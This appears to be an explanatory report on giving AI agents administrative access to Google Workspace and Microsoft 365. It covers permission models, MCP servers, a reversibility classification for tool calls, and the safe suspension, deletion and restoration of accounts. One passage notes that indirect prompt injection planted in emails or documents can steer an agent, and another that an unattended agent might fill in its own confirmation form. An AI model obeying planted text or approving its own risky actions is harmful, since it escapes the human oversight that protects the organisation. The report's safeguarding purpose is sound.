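# Delegating administrative work in cloud workspaces to AI agents: which operations can be undone, and how to stage approvals

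## How AI agents come to administer a cloud workspace

A cloud workspace is a suite of office applications (email, calendars, shared documents, chat) that a provider runs on its own servers and an organisation uses over the internet. Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 are the best known. *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026) reports that Google's suite alone has 4 billion users and 13 million organisations. Each organisation has its own area of the suite, called a tenant, which holds its accounts, settings and data and keeps them separate from those of other organisations.

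When people join an organisation, change departments or leave, an administrator of its cloud workspace creates accounts, changes their groups or decides who takes over a calendar. Organisations have long automated parts of this work with scripts, which follow the same fixed steps every time. Some now give it to AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model reads a request in ordinary language, works out the steps and carries them out by calling software tools. An agent can handle a request for which nobody wrote a script. It can also misread the request, and the damage then depends largely on whether anyone can undo the change.

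### What a tenant contains

A tenant's directory is the master list of its accounts, groups and devices. A group is a named list of accounts. It often serves as both a mailing list and an access list, so a small edit to a group can have effects elsewhere in the tenant. If someone shares a folder with the finance group, for example, every member can open it, and a person who leaves the group loses access even though nobody changed the folder's own settings.

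An administrator role is a set of rights over the tenant that the organisation assigns to an account. A help-desk role might allow password resets and little else, while a "super administrator" in Google Workspace can change almost anything. The audit log is the provider's record of who did what, and when. It helps an administrator find a mistake, but it does not keep copies of deleted documents.

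An agent usually acts under a person's account, which complicates the "who" in that record. This year Google has been adding log fields that help identify the actor. Releasebot's *Google Workspace Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reprints Google's weekly notices, includes a November notice announcing an "Actor application name" field for the Google Classroom log, part of a wider expansion across Workspace. The field lets an investigator distinguish a change that Dana's manager made by hand from one that an application made in the manager's name.

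Soft deletion hides an object, such as a file moved to the trash, but keeps it restorable for a fixed time called the retention window. After hard deletion, the provider can no longer restore the object. Soft deletion commonly becomes hard deletion automatically when the window closes, so a mistake that an administrator could have fixed quickly becomes permanent if nobody notices it in time.

### One request, from words to record

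Suppose a manager types "remove Dana from the finance group" into an agent. Roughly the following happens.

1. The agent's software passes the sentence to the model, together with a list of the tools on offer. Each tool has a name, a description and the inputs it needs.
2. The model has a first name and a loose description, but the directory works with exact addresses. The agent therefore looks both up. If the tenant has two Danas, or one group for finance staff and another for finance managers, the model must choose or ask.
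3. The model writes a tool call: a single structured request that names the tool, for instance "remove group member", and fills in one group address and one account address.
4. The agent's software sends the call to the server that offers the tool. Most current agents do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents find and call tools. The program that offers the tools is an MCP server.
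5. The request travels with an access token, a string of characters that the provider issued earlier, when someone approved the connection. The token stands for a particular account and for a set of scopes, which are the kinds of data and action that the approval covered.
6. The server translates the call into a request to the suite's API (application programming interface), the set of commands that the suite accepts from other programs. The API checks the token, its scopes and the account's rights. If they are in order, it deletes the membership record and the log gains an entry.

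The check in step 6 covers only permission. If the model picked the wrong Dana in step 2, the request is still valid, and the API removes the wrong person.

A further check can go in several places. A developer can instruct the model to ask whenever a name is ambiguous. This takes little effort, but it relies on the same model that may be making the error. Google's setup guide for its MCP servers also warns of indirect prompt injection, in which text planted in an email or document steers a model that reads it, and such text could lead the model to ignore the instruction. Checks outside the model do not share this weakness. The agent's software can display the finished tool call and wait for a click. A gateway between the agent and the suite can block certain tools or hold their calls for approval. The MCP server can send back a question before it acts, and an administrator can narrow the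 token's scopes or the account's role so that the API refuses the request. The audit log can only show a change after it has been made.

Scopes give less precise control than they appear to. One of the two Gmail scopes in Google's guide, "gmail.compose", covers both writing drafts and sending messages. An organisation that wants an agent to write drafts but never send messages cannot enforce that limit through this scope, and has to rely on the list of tools or on a confirmation step.

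### Whose permission the agent carries

An agent can hold two kinds of permission. With delegated user permission, one person signs in and approves the connection, and the agent can then do at most what that person could do. Google's servers work this way by default. An access token expires after about an hour, but the software can also obtain a refresh token, which lets it fetch new access tokens without another sign-in, so the agent can still have access after the person has stopped paying attention to it.

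The alternative is organisation-wide permission, which Google calls domain-wide delegation. An administrator creates a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, and authorises it once for a list of scopes. The program can then act as any user in the tenant within those scopes, without anyone else's approval.

The difference matters when something goes wrong. Suppose the request about Dana came from someone in sales who has no rights over the finance group. The API would reject the request from an agent with that person's delegated permission, but accept it from an agent that runs on a service account and acts as an administrator. If the second agent confused two mailboxes or repeated a faulty step across a list, those changes would go through too. Its only limit is the set of scopes the administrator approved, perhaps a year earlier for some other purpose.

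Delegated permission can still be broad. If a super administrator signs in and approves administrative scopes, the agent's reach is close to that of a service account. Ganglani (2026), in *Google Workspace AI Agent Permissions and Audit Trail*, recommends granting the smallest workable scopes, requiring human approval for risky actions, and recording consent, token use and actions in a single timeline.

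Microsoft 365 makes the same division under other names. Programs reach its directory (Microsoft Entra ID), mail and files through an API called Microsoft Graph. "Delegated permissions" let a program act for a signed-in user. "Application permissions" let it act with no user present, often across the whole tenant, once an administrator has consented. Anyone setting up an agent to manage Microsoft accounts through Graph therefore faces the same choice, whichever company wrote the agent's tools.

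### The routes in use

Google offers two routes of its own, both generally available since 24 November 2026. According to Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026), its hosted MCP servers are for agents that run in the cloud or on the web, while the Workspace CLI, a command-line tool, is for agents that work in a developer's terminal or an isolated test environment. The servers cover eight applications, with the note-taking application Keep to follow, but their coverage varies a good deal. Two days after the release, Smith (2026) compared each server with the ordinary API in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*. The table below follows that comparison except on sending mail. Smith found that Google had reserved sending, replying and forwarding for selected partners, but a day later Kowalski (2026) reported in *Google documents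 seven new Gmail MCP operations* that Google had documented all three, along with four mailbox tools.

| Application | What an agent can do through Google's server | What the ordinary API adds |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Search and read mail, create drafts, label, move to trash or spam; send, reply and forward under the newer documentation | Filters, settings |
| Drive | Search, read, create and copy files, upload a new version | Move, rename, share, trash |
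| Docs | Read and edit, including as suggestions | Very little |
| Sheets | Read and write values and formulas, insert rows and columns, format | Creating a spreadsheet, some rarer edits |
| Slides | Read and edit | Very little |
| Calendar | Create, change and delete events, answer invitations | Creating and sharing calendars, settings |
| Chat | Search and send messages | Managing chat spaces |
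| Tasks | Create, read, change and delete | Very little |

None of these servers manages accounts or groups. Google's setup guide also describes a People server, but the scopes it lists for that server are read-only. An agent could use it to look Dana up but not to remove Dana from anything.

Parekh (2026) reports in *Google Puts a Toll Gate on AI Agents* that Google's servers require a user's approval before an agent sends email, changes who can open a Drive file or makes bulk edits. The approval step for Drive access seems to conflict with Smith's finding that the Drive server has no sharing tool. However, the public preview that Google (2026) opened on 1 May listed "permissions management" for Drive, so the tool may be available only to some customers.

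According to Google's guide, when a service account attempts a sensitive action, the servers still return a confirmation form for a person to complete. The form protects the tenant only if the agent's software shows it to someone. An agent that runs overnight on a service account may have nobody to show it to, so its developer has to decide whether the agent then stops or fills in the form itself.

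Google (2026) announced the AI control center on 8 May. Administrators use this part of the Admin console (the website where they run a tenant) to manage what generative AI and agents can reach in Workspace data. According to notices collected by Releasebot, a control added in November lets administrators decide whether workflows built in Workspace Studio, Google's automation tool, may share information with other people or modify shared resources.

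To manage the directory itself, organisations use connectors from other companies. Cequence's *Google Workspace Admin MCP server*, for example, has tools that create, suspend and delete accounts, reset passwords, add and remove group members, wipe phones and laptops, and set the tenant's rules on passwords and two-factor sign-in. An agent can carry out a request such as "Remove Dana from the finance group" with a single call.

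The connector uses domain-wide delegation, and Cequence advises using a service account rather than a user's credentials so that the connection does not depend on one employee, who may leave. This is sensible, but it gives the connector wider reach. Cequence also mentions a limit of 2,400 queries per minute for bulk operations. At one account per query, a faulty loop could process every employee's account at a mid-sized company before anyone checked the logs. According to the documentation, an organisation can limit this risk by leaving deletion out of the tools it exposes, or by running a read-only server for agents that only write reports. Cequence also recommends testing any automation first on a part of the directory that has no active users.

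### Google's rule for agents from February 2027

Google published a Workspace AI Tools Addendum to its developer terms along with the servers. Smith quotes the addendum as requiring any tool that "is or is driven by an AI Agent" to reach Workspace through a Google MCP server from 1 February 2027. Faisal (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Own Servers to Reach Gmail*, reports that the command-line tool also satisfies the rule. The terms forbid disguising an agent as ordinary software, and Google can cut off a tool or suspend an account that breaks them. An agent that keeps calling the ordinary APIs will still get responses, but at the lowest usage limits. Scripts and backup jobs that involve no AI are unaffected.

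The Addendum also lets developers process Workspace data only for tasks that a user has authorised, requires them to delete it when the user disconnects, and bars them from training models on it. Google can also impose a 30-day limit on keeping material that a tool derives from the data, and Smith's list of such material includes "organisational graphs". A saved record of who belonged to which group before an agent made changes could help undo mistakes, but it resembles an organisational graph, and it is unclear whether the limit would apply to it.

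*Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*, published in The Information, reported that customers and developers objected quickly. Peter Liu, whose company Compound runs agents for financial services, has to rebuild a calendar connector and thinks Google wants everyone on MCP so it can limit what agents do. Joshua McKenty, who heads the security company Polyguard, worries that Google's own agents will get privileges that no competitor has. Google replied that the change protects user data and its infrastructure from automated misuse, that its own agents follow the same rules, and that it is working to close the gap between the MCP servers and the older APIs.

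Liu is probably right about the constraint, but the confirmations depend on it, because Google cannot require confirmation before a bulk edit if agents can bypass the server that implements it. McKenty's worry had some support at launch. Smith noted that Anthropic's connector for its Claude models advertised sending mail and moving Drive files, while the public servers offered neither. The Gmail documentation that Kowalski reported narrows that gap, but the difference in Drive remains.

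For administrative work, the bigger uncertainty is whether the rule covers the administrator APIs. Faisal lists the applications it applies to, which are the same eight that the servers cover and do not include the directory. Smith refers more loosely to "the rest of Workspace". If the rule did extend to the directory, agents would have no Google MCP server for managing accounts, which makes it more plausible, though not certain, that the rule covers only the eight applications. Agents might still be able to use the command-line tool. An earlier Google tool, gws, reached virtually the whole suite according to Techzine's *Google CLI simplifies Workspace for AI agents*, but it is unclear whether the November release has the same range. An organisation that relies on a third-party connector for this work would do well to get an answer from Google before February. Whether or not the rule covers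 the directory, a connector that calls the administrator APIs directly bypasses Google's MCP servers and their built-in confirmations, so any approval step before an account is deleted has to come from the connector or the organisation itself.

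## What makes an action reversible

An organisation that builds its own approval step has to choose which tool calls to hold. Holding every change would fill people's day with approvals, while holding none would mean relying on repairing mistakes afterwards. The choice depends largely on which changes someone can undo, and a change may not be fully reversible even when an undo command exists.

Researchers studied reversibility long before agents had access to office software. In automated planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the starting state, as Kang, Cho and colleagues explain in *POLAR* (2026). In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, researchers trained programs to avoid states from which they could not reset themselves, and penalised side effects that made other states unreachable. *Learning to Undo* (2025)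 extends that work with a program that steps back when a move goes much worse than expected, which cut falls in a simple cliff-walking game by more than 99.8%. Unlike a game, a workspace may not return completely to its previous state, because other people may already have read an email the agent sent.

### Three requirements for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, offer a definition that takes those other people into account. A change is exactly restorable only if all of the following hold:

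- A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history that the actor can open or in a copy saved before the change.
- The actor already has the right to write that state back, without another person's help.
- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The "actor" here is whoever's authority the agent uses. An agent with an administrator's rights may therefore be able to undo a mistake that an agent with an ordinary employee's rights cannot.

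Any one of the requirements can fail while the others hold. Suppose an agent tidies up a planning document and removes twelve colleagues from its access list. The agent has the right to add people and no outsider is involved, so it could restore the twelve if it had their names. Drive's log can supply them because it includes the user whose access changed. But according to Google's *Drive log events*, Drive logs most of these events only if the file's owner has a supported edition of Workspace (one of certain licence tiers). If the owner has some other licence and the agent saved no copy of the list, someone has to remember the twelve names.

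An agent may also lack the authority to undo an action. For example, an agent working with Dana's permission transfers ownership of her budget file to a colleague in the same company. The previous owner is known and the file has stayed in the company, but a transfer makes the previous owner a writer, according to the copy of Google's Drive reference in Debian's *drive_v3.permissions.html*. A writer can edit a file but cannot take ownership of it, so Dana has to ask the colleague or an administrator to give it back.

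An agent that mistakenly opens a file to anyone with the link can restore the exact settings five minutes later if the log holds the file's previous visibility and the agent has permission to change it back. Someone outside may still have read the file in the meantime. Google logs edits and downloads by people who have not signed in, but not their views, so an empty log does not prove that nobody read it.

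### Restoration, compensation and severity

When exact restoration is impossible, a further action can sometimes offset the change, leaving only known, limited harm. If an agent posts the wrong date for a fire drill in a staff chat, it can post a correction. People have still read the wrong date, but the only harm is a little confusion. This is called compensation, an idea that comes from databases. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) trace it to Garcia-Molina and Salem's 1987 description of "sagas", long jobs in which each step has a matching step to offset it.

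Waghmare and Sufi argue that a refund or delete command does not by itself show that an action's consequences have a limit, so anyone who calls an action compensable should state the cost and what will remain afterwards. In one of their database tests, deleting a newly created table left a small internal table behind. Most users could accept that, but the database was no longer identical to the original.

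The two papers classify sent email differently. Zhai and colleagues give it as an example of a compensable action, because the sender can follow up with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Which view fits probably depends on the content. A correction is enough to fix a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the disclosure of a salary list to a competitor. A rule for an email tool has to cover both cases, and following the stricter view adds only an extra approval.

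An action's reversibility is separate from how much harm it does. Version history can fully restore a shift rota that an agent overwrote, but that does not help a ward that had no nurse overnight. A new ticket at a known price can replace a flight cancelled by mistake, but the passenger may still miss a court hearing. Conversely, nobody can recall a thank-you note that reached a supplier a day early, but the mistake does little harm. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi present their classes as a supplement to limits based on severity and authorisation.

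### The five classes

Their scheme sorts tool calls into five classes, each with a suggested policy. The workspace examples in the table are illustrations.

| Class | Meaning | Default policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act without asking | Read a calendar |
| R1, restorable | All three requirements hold | Act, then notify | Edit a private document that has a version history |
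| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or spend from a pre-approved budget | Post a notice in a staff chat |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort; also covers changes to access, credentials and availability | Ask every time | Reset a password |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction or anything else that nobody can recall or make good | Never act alone | Email a file to a client |

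A person can still explicitly authorise an R4 action. If a call has several effects, the most serious class applies, so a call that edits a document and mails it to a client is R4. Any call the system does not recognise is also R4.

An organisation can lower the class of a tool if it records a reason. The most useful reason is prior-state capture, in which the organisation's software saves a copy of whatever the call will overwrite. This can make an otherwise unrecoverable edit restorable. The software must confirm the copy before the call goes ahead, or the original class applies. A saved copy of a private file justifies a lower class only for edits to that file, not for any payment, change of access or automated workflow that the edit sets off. No reason can lower the class of a disclosure.

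R3 is the least tidy of the five because it combines changes that need someone else's help to undo with all changes to access. An agent that wrongly removes Dana from the finance group can often put her back with one call. The removal looks like R1, but the scheme puts it in R3 because it changes access. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge this mixture as a limitation. There is still a case for caution with access, since the agent may not know which folders depend on the group.

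### One tool, two very different calls

A tool's name is a poor guide to whether its actions can be undone. The same command for sharing a Drive document can make an almost harmless change or an irreversible one. Google's *REST Resource* page on Drive permissions lists four kinds of recipient: a user, a group, a domain (everyone in an organisation) and "anyone". The caller must give an email address to share with a user or a group, but no further detail to share with "anyone".

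Suppose a manager asks an agent to share a document with Dana, who works in the same company. The agent makes a call with the type "user", the role "reader" and Dana's address. Drive adds one entry to the document's access list and returns an identifier for it. Deleting that entry restores the list exactly. The call meets all three requirements because the record exists, the agent has the authority and no outsider is involved. However, the scheme's blanket rule for access changes would still put it in R3.

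Dana may have read the document in the meantime. The short definition of R1 requires that nobody outside the actor's control has observed the change, so whether her reading it matters depends on who the actor is. Dana is inside if the actor is the whole company, but arguably outside if it is one manager. This makes little difference for a lunch menu, but it matters for a list of planned redundancies. An organisation that adopts the scheme has to decide for itself who counts as outside, probably by treating some documents as confidential within the company.

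If the agent makes the same call with "anyone" as the type and no address, the call is R4. Deleting the entry restores the original access list, but strangers may already have opened the document or saved a copy, and the deletion can't undo that.

Two of Drive's safeguards apply when the agent shares a file with a user or group, but not when it creates a public link. By default, Google emails the user or group, so Dana might reply that she should not have access. According to Debian's copy of the reference, this email isn't available for other types of recipient, so a public link goes live without one. The caller can also set an expiry date of up to a year for a user or group, but not for "anyone", so a public link stays open until someone closes it. If the agent shares a folder publicly, everything inside it can become public too.

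### Circumstances the call does not contain

A call's arguments still omit much of the information needed to classify it. For example, a group address can look internal even though the group allows members from outside the company. Google's log marks a file shared with such a group as "shared externally", even if the group currently has no outside members. The log uses the same label when an administrator has turned off external sharing, although outsiders in the group then cannot open the file. An agent that sees only the address cannot distinguish these cases.

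A deleted file can be restored only until its retention window closes, so a claim that deletion is reversible should include the length of the window and some reason to expect that people will notice a mistake within it.

What the log records depends partly on staff licences, which is why the twelve names were missing. An organisation that moves some staff to a different edition may lose log entries it was relying on, even if the agent and its tools stay the same.

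Restoring an earlier version can also erase other people's later work. If an agent damages one paragraph of a report and a colleague then rewrites another, restoring the whole earlier version removes both changes. Waghmare and Sufi confirmed this in tests on files and databases. Access lists have a similar problem. According to Debian's copy of the reference, Drive does not support simultaneous permission changes to one file and applies only the last update. An agent that restores a list while a colleague is editing it may therefore cancel the colleague's change or lose its own.

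Waghmare and Sufi's software gives each tool a starting class based on its broadest possible effect, then applies rules that lower the class for particular arguments. A Drive sharing tool would start at R4 because it can create public links. A rule could lower the class when the sharing type is "user" and the address is on a named list of employees.

Such rules should describe a safe form of the call, not just exclude an obvious danger. A rule that lowered the class whenever the type was anything except "anyone" would let an agent share a contract with a competitor's personal address. Even a well-written rule checks only the call's arguments, so it cannot account for a colleague's later edits, or for a group's outside members unless the software looks them up.

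### What the labels look like across 536 tools

To apply the scheme, Waghmare and Sufi built a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers and drafted its labels with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, again with AI assistance, and rated 148. The other two, both from the payments company Stripe, were left unrated because there was too little evidence about how they worked.

| Class in the registry | Tools | Share of registry | Tools rated in the review | Label unchanged |
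|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1% | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 5.8% | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 18 | 3.4% | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 39 | 7.3% | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5% | 34 | 30 |
| Total | 536 | | 148 | 75 |

Most of the tools only read. Of the 203 that can change something, 115 (57%) carry the irreversible label and 31 (15%) are restorable. The registry counts tools, not calls, and labels each tool by its broadest effect, so these figures don't show what share of an agent's changes are irreversible. For example, a sharing tool that people use almost entirely among colleagues can still count as R4.

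In the review, 75 of the 148 ratings (51%) matched the draft labels, 67 were higher, and six were lower. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only a tenth of the R0 tools. This lowered the match rate because most disagreements were in the middle of the scale. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would give a match rate of about 74%.

Nearly all the labels at the two ends of the scale stayed the same, but only one of the 31 tools labelled "restorable" kept its label. Fifteen moved to "compensable", ten to "hard to recover" and five to "irreversible". The reasons included different assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change made by the tool, who could reverse it, and whether to allow for the tool failing.

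None of this shows which set of labels is right. Sufi co-authored the scheme and gave only the first nine ratings one at a time. For the other 139, Sufi approved batches of ratings proposed by an AI. At least one proposal wrongly classed a browser search tool as having no effect, although the tool could write its output to a file. Waghmare and Sufi therefore do not claim independent agreement. The review is better evidence that the definition of "restorable" is open to interpretation. An organisation can use the R0 and R4 labels as a starting point, but when a tool is said to be restorable, it should test that claim in its own tenant before letting an agent act on it.

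### Changes that send notifications

People disagree about whether a change is restorable when it also triggers an email, as many changes in office software do. If the agent shares a document with Dana, it can later restore the access list but cannot recall the notice in her inbox.

Under Waghmare and Sufi's current specification, a change can be reversible even if it triggers an automatic notification, as long as the change's own effects are recoverable. The specification distinguishes such notifications from content that an agent sets out to deliver. This reading has practical appeal. If every automatic email made a change irreversible, almost any shared file or calendar entry would need approval, and people would soon approve requests without reading them.

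On the wider reading, the notice is an effect like any other. Dana may act on it before the agent corrects the mistake, and a title like "Redundancies, final list" reveals a lot by itself. Debian's copy of the Drive reference also includes an option to add custom text to the sharing email, so an agent could put the substance of a document into a nominally incidental notice. A reviewer who reads the rule this way will give many tools a higher class, which may account for some of the 67 increases.

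Waghmare and Sufi keep the narrower reading but concede that the boundary needs clearer guidance. Their reading seems reasonable for a standard notice to a colleague, but much less so when the notice goes outside the organisation or contains text that the agent wrote. Developers can sometimes avoid the question by switching off the email when they share with a user or group, but Drive always sends one for a transfer of ownership.

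### The reversibility of a whole task

A task usually involves several tools, and Zhai and colleagues propose a single number for all of them. They divide actions into idempotent (their term for actions that only read), reversible, compensable and irreversible. The reversibility ratio is then:

reversibility ratio = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) ÷ all tools available for the task

One of their test tasks is planning an event in 15 steps. Eight steps search for information or prepare drafts, and an agent can either undo these or doesn't need to. Five are compensable: sending a proposal, booking a venue, ordering catering, sending invitations and sending a reminder. The other two are payments, which are irreversible. If each step has its own tool, the ratio is 8 ÷ 15, or about 0.53.

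An organisation can raise the ratio by changing the agent's tools. If a person makes the payments, the agent has 13 tools and the ratio becomes 8 ÷ 13, about 0.62. If the agent then only drafts the proposal, invitations and reminder for someone else to send, three more tools become reversible, raising the ratio to 11 ÷ 13, about 0.85. The disagreement about sent email does not affect this calculation, because compensable and irreversible tools both count against the ratio.

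Zhai and colleagues also predict that in a run of *n* actions, the expected number that cause an unavoidable loss if the user changes course is at least (1 − ratio) × *n*. For a 15-action run of the event task, the minimum is seven. But the ratio is based on available tools, not actions, so the prediction holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent might never use its payment tool, or might have one email tool among twenty and use it fifty times.

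Their experiments partly support the ratio. They ran agents on simulated tasks, changed the user's instructions partway through and scored the results from 1 to 5. They compared an agent that had to undo conflicting work with one that knew the final instructions from the start. With a ratio of 1, the gap between the two was 0.19 points. It widened to 0.77 at a ratio of 0.75, but narrowed to 0.68 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.25. Each score rests on a few dozen runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, having any tools without an exact undo seems to have mattered more than how many there were.

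The ratio also doesn't reflect the order of the steps. In the event task, the first compensable action comes ninth, so if a manager changes the plan during the first eight steps, nothing outside the agent's drafts needs repair. An agent that sent the proposal first would have the same ratio but would lose that protection immediately. Zhai and colleagues recommend postponing irreversible steps where possible, which an organisation can do without changing its tools.

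## User accounts: suspension, deletion and restoration

With user accounts, an organisation can usually leave the irreversible step until last. In Google Workspace and Microsoft 365, an administrator can lock an account without deleting anything, and can usually restore a deleted account within a few weeks of deletion.

### Creating and renaming an account

An agent can create a Google account with a single request that gives a name, an address and a password. Deleting the account undoes most of the effects of creating it, but the organisation may still pay for the time it existed. On the flexible billing plan, Google charges half the monthly fee for an account that exists from 1 April to 15 April.

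A new account can also start with unintended access. Google's *Manage user accounts*, a guide for developers, describes the "visitor" accounts given to outsiders who are invited to work on a Drive file. If an agent creates an account with the same username as a visitor, Google converts the visitor's account into a full one and keeps its file permissions. A new employee named Dana could therefore open files that someone had shared with a visitor also named Dana.

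Changing a renamed account back to its old name does not restore everything. After a rename, Google keeps the old address as an alias, a second address that delivers to the same inbox, so mail still arrives, but the person must sign in with the new address. Google warns that people who use ChromeOS, its operating system for laptops, get a new profile and lose the information saved in the old one. An administrator may also have to rebuild any searches and retention policies that filter by the old address in Vault, Google's tool for keeping records for legal purposes.

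Google's command for deleting a user accepts an alias as well as a main address. Suppose Dana has changed her surname, and her manager asks an agent to delete her old address, which is now an alias. If the agent passes that address to this command, it deletes Dana's whole account.

In Microsoft 365, the sign-in name is part of the web address of a person's OneDrive, their personal file store. Microsoft says that after a rename, links to files the person has shared stop working until they share the files again, and automated workflows that refer to the old address fail. Changing the name back should restore the old address, but it would probably break any links created in the meantime.

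### Passwords and open sessions

An administrator can replace a password but cannot look up the old one. A mistaken reset therefore locks the user out until someone gives them the new password, and anyone else who sees that password may be able to sign in. Google's API accepts passwords in clear text, so an agent's log of its tool calls may contain one. A developer can avoid this by having the connector generate the password without passing it through the model.

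Ending someone's sessions is easier to put right, because the person can sign in again. The more common problem is that some access remains. In Google Workspace, an administrator ends sessions by resetting the user's sign-in cookies, the small files that keep a browser signed in. According to Google, this does not sign the person out of apps such as Gmail or Drive for desktop, and administrators revoke third-party apps' access separately. If Dana connected an outside company's agent to her account, someone should revoke that connection too.

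In Entra, an administrator disables the account and revokes its refresh tokens, but access tokens already in use keep working until they expire, by default after an hour. Microsoft adds that other applications may issue their own session tokens when someone signs in with a Microsoft account. Entra cannot revoke these directly, so Dana might stay signed in to an expenses system after her Microsoft account is disabled.

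Organisations often wipe a leaver's phone or laptop at the same stage. A wipe permanently erases the device's data, so any file stored only there is lost. The wipe cannot start until the device connects to the internet, so an offline laptop keeps its data until then.

### Why suspension comes first

Google's suspension and Microsoft's sign-in block both keep a person out but leave the account and its data in place, and an administrator can lift either at any time. Google's *Delete an administrator account* recommends suspending the account first and suggests checking the log for unauthorised actions before deleting it. Microsoft's seven-step guide to removing a former employee begins with preventing sign-in and ends with deleting the account.

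Suspension still has drawbacks, which differ between the suites. The table draws on Google's *Suspend a user temporarily* and Microsoft's guidance on blocking sign-in. Microsoft's guidance does not mention meetings, so its entry for them is inferred from the fact that the mailbox keeps working.

| While the account is locked | Google: suspended | Microsoft 365: sign-in blocked |
|---|---|---|
| New mail | Blocked | Keeps arriving |
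| Meetings | Existing events stay on invitees' calendars; new invitations blocked | Existing events and new invitations probably unaffected |
| Shared files | Collaborators can still view and edit them | No data deleted |
| Licence | Charged at the full rate | Still in use unless an administrator removes it |
| Open sessions | Browser sessions end, but the user can finish an open chat | End within 60 minutes |

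How a provider handles a suspended user's mail matters most when the suspension was a mistake. If an agent suspends the wrong person's Google account on a Friday and someone reactivates it on Monday, that person has probably missed the weekend's messages, because Google blocks them and does not mention delivering them later. With Microsoft, the messages would be in the user's mailbox. If the organisation runs a YouTube channel or business listing through a shared "Brand Account", Google also transfers the suspended user's share to another owner, and reactivation may not return it.

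Google advises against deleting an account just to save the cost of its licence, and offers archiving instead. An archived account needs a separate Archived User licence, but according to Google's *Archive former employee accounts*, archiving frees the ordinary licence for someone else within 24 hours. While archived, the account cannot receive mail or invitations. An agent asked to "free up Dana's licence" could reasonably choose either deletion or archiving, so the instruction should name one.

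In Microsoft 365, if an administrator removes a user's licence but keeps the account, Microsoft permanently deletes the person's mail, contacts and calendar after 30 days. Because the account still exists, it does not appear in the list of deleted users, where an administrator might notice a mistake. The files in OneDrive last longer. Microsoft's *OneDrive retention and deletion* explains that an unlicensed OneDrive moves to an archive on the 93rd day without a licence.

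### Moving data before deletion

When an organisation deletes a Google account, it loses any data that only that user owned and nobody transferred. A super administrator can transfer Drive files and the main calendar as part of the deletion, while other administrators must transfer data beforehand. If a transfer fails during deletion, Google stops the deletion and leaves the account and its data untouched.

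Google announced that from early 2026 it would delete secondary calendars, such as one that a team uses to plan holidays, along with their owner's account. Its instructions still include the old rule alongside the new one, so it is safer to transfer these calendars separately before deleting the account.

If an administrator restores the user later, the transferred files stay with their new owner, so undoing the transfer takes further work. Some shared files may also have moved without their folder, so the new owner can find them only by searching. The original arrangement is much easier to rebuild if the agent saves a list of files and folders before the transfer.

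Some teams use Workspace without verifying that they own a web domain. When an administrator removes a user from one of these teams, Google converts the account into a personal one, and the person keeps any files that nobody transferred, which the organisation can no longer manage. An agent that treats "remove" as "delete" could therefore let someone who has just left keep company documents.

### Restoring a deleted Google account

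Google allows an organisation to restore a deleted user for up to 20 days. According to Google's *Restore a recently deleted user*, the organisation also needs an unassigned licence for the service and edition the user had, and the domain must still belong to the same Workspace account. An organisation on an annual plan may give a departing user's licence to their replacement the same day, and then need another to restore the account.

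Administrators with lesser rights can delete a user, but only a super administrator can restore one. An agent given a limited role, as is usually advised, can therefore delete a user by mistake and be unable to undo it. The limited role is still the better choice, as long as a super administrator is available to restore the user within the restoration window.

An agent can delete a user by email address, but the command that restores the user accepts only a unique ID. If the agent recorded just the address, it must first search the list of recently deleted users to find the ID. Saving the ID before each deletion avoids this step.

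Reusing a username complicates restoration. Suppose an agent deletes the account of Dana Price, whose address begins with "dana", and a week later a new employee, Dana Patel, receives the same address. Google permits this during the 20 days. To give Price her account and address back, an administrator must first rename or delete Patel's account. Renaming it leaves the shared address as one of Patel's aliases, which the administrator must also remove. If a group has taken the address instead, the administrator must change the group's address or delete the group. These steps do not retrieve the messages for Price that Patel received and may have read.

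Restoring a deleted account usually takes less than 24 hours, but in rare cases up to five days. It brings back the person's Gmail, their main calendar and any Drive files that had not been transferred. If the account was suspended before deletion, or its data was transferred, it comes back suspended and someone has to reactivate it. An organisation with several Google services may also have to reassign some licences by hand.

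Records in Vault are an exception to the 20 days. Once an administrator deletes a user, Vault's retention rules no longer protect that user's data. Google can purge the data immediately, and restoring the user does not bring it back. However, Google will not delete a user who is on litigation hold (an order to preserve records for a legal case) until an administrator lifts the hold. An agent should not have permission to lift holds.

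Google once allowed only five days to restore a deleted account (Google, 2012), and it announced the current 20-day window in *Increasing user undeletion window to 20 days* (2017). A model may have learned either number from old pages, and Google could change the window again. An agent should therefore look up the window when it deletes an account and give the person in charge an exact deadline for objecting.

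### Restoring or purging an Entra account

Entra keeps a deleted user for 30 days, during which anyone with the User Administrator role can restore the account. Microsoft's *Recover from deletions* lists what comes back with it, including group memberships, administrator roles and access to applications. When the 30 days end, permanent deletion begins and nobody can stop it. According to Microsoft's *Restore or remove a recently deleted user*, neither the customer nor Microsoft's support staff can restore a permanently deleted account.

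A User Administrator can also purge a deleted account early, so an agent with that role can delete a user with one call and make the deletion permanent with another. The organisation can create a new account with the same name and address, but Microsoft says it will have a new object ID, the identifier that ties an account to its groups and permissions. Someone then has to rebuild those connections by hand.

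Microsoft's *Recoverability best practices* recommends extra access checks for permanent deletion and administrator rights that last only as long as a task requires. It is probably simpler not to give an agent the purge tool. The organisation loses little, since Entra purges deleted accounts anyway.

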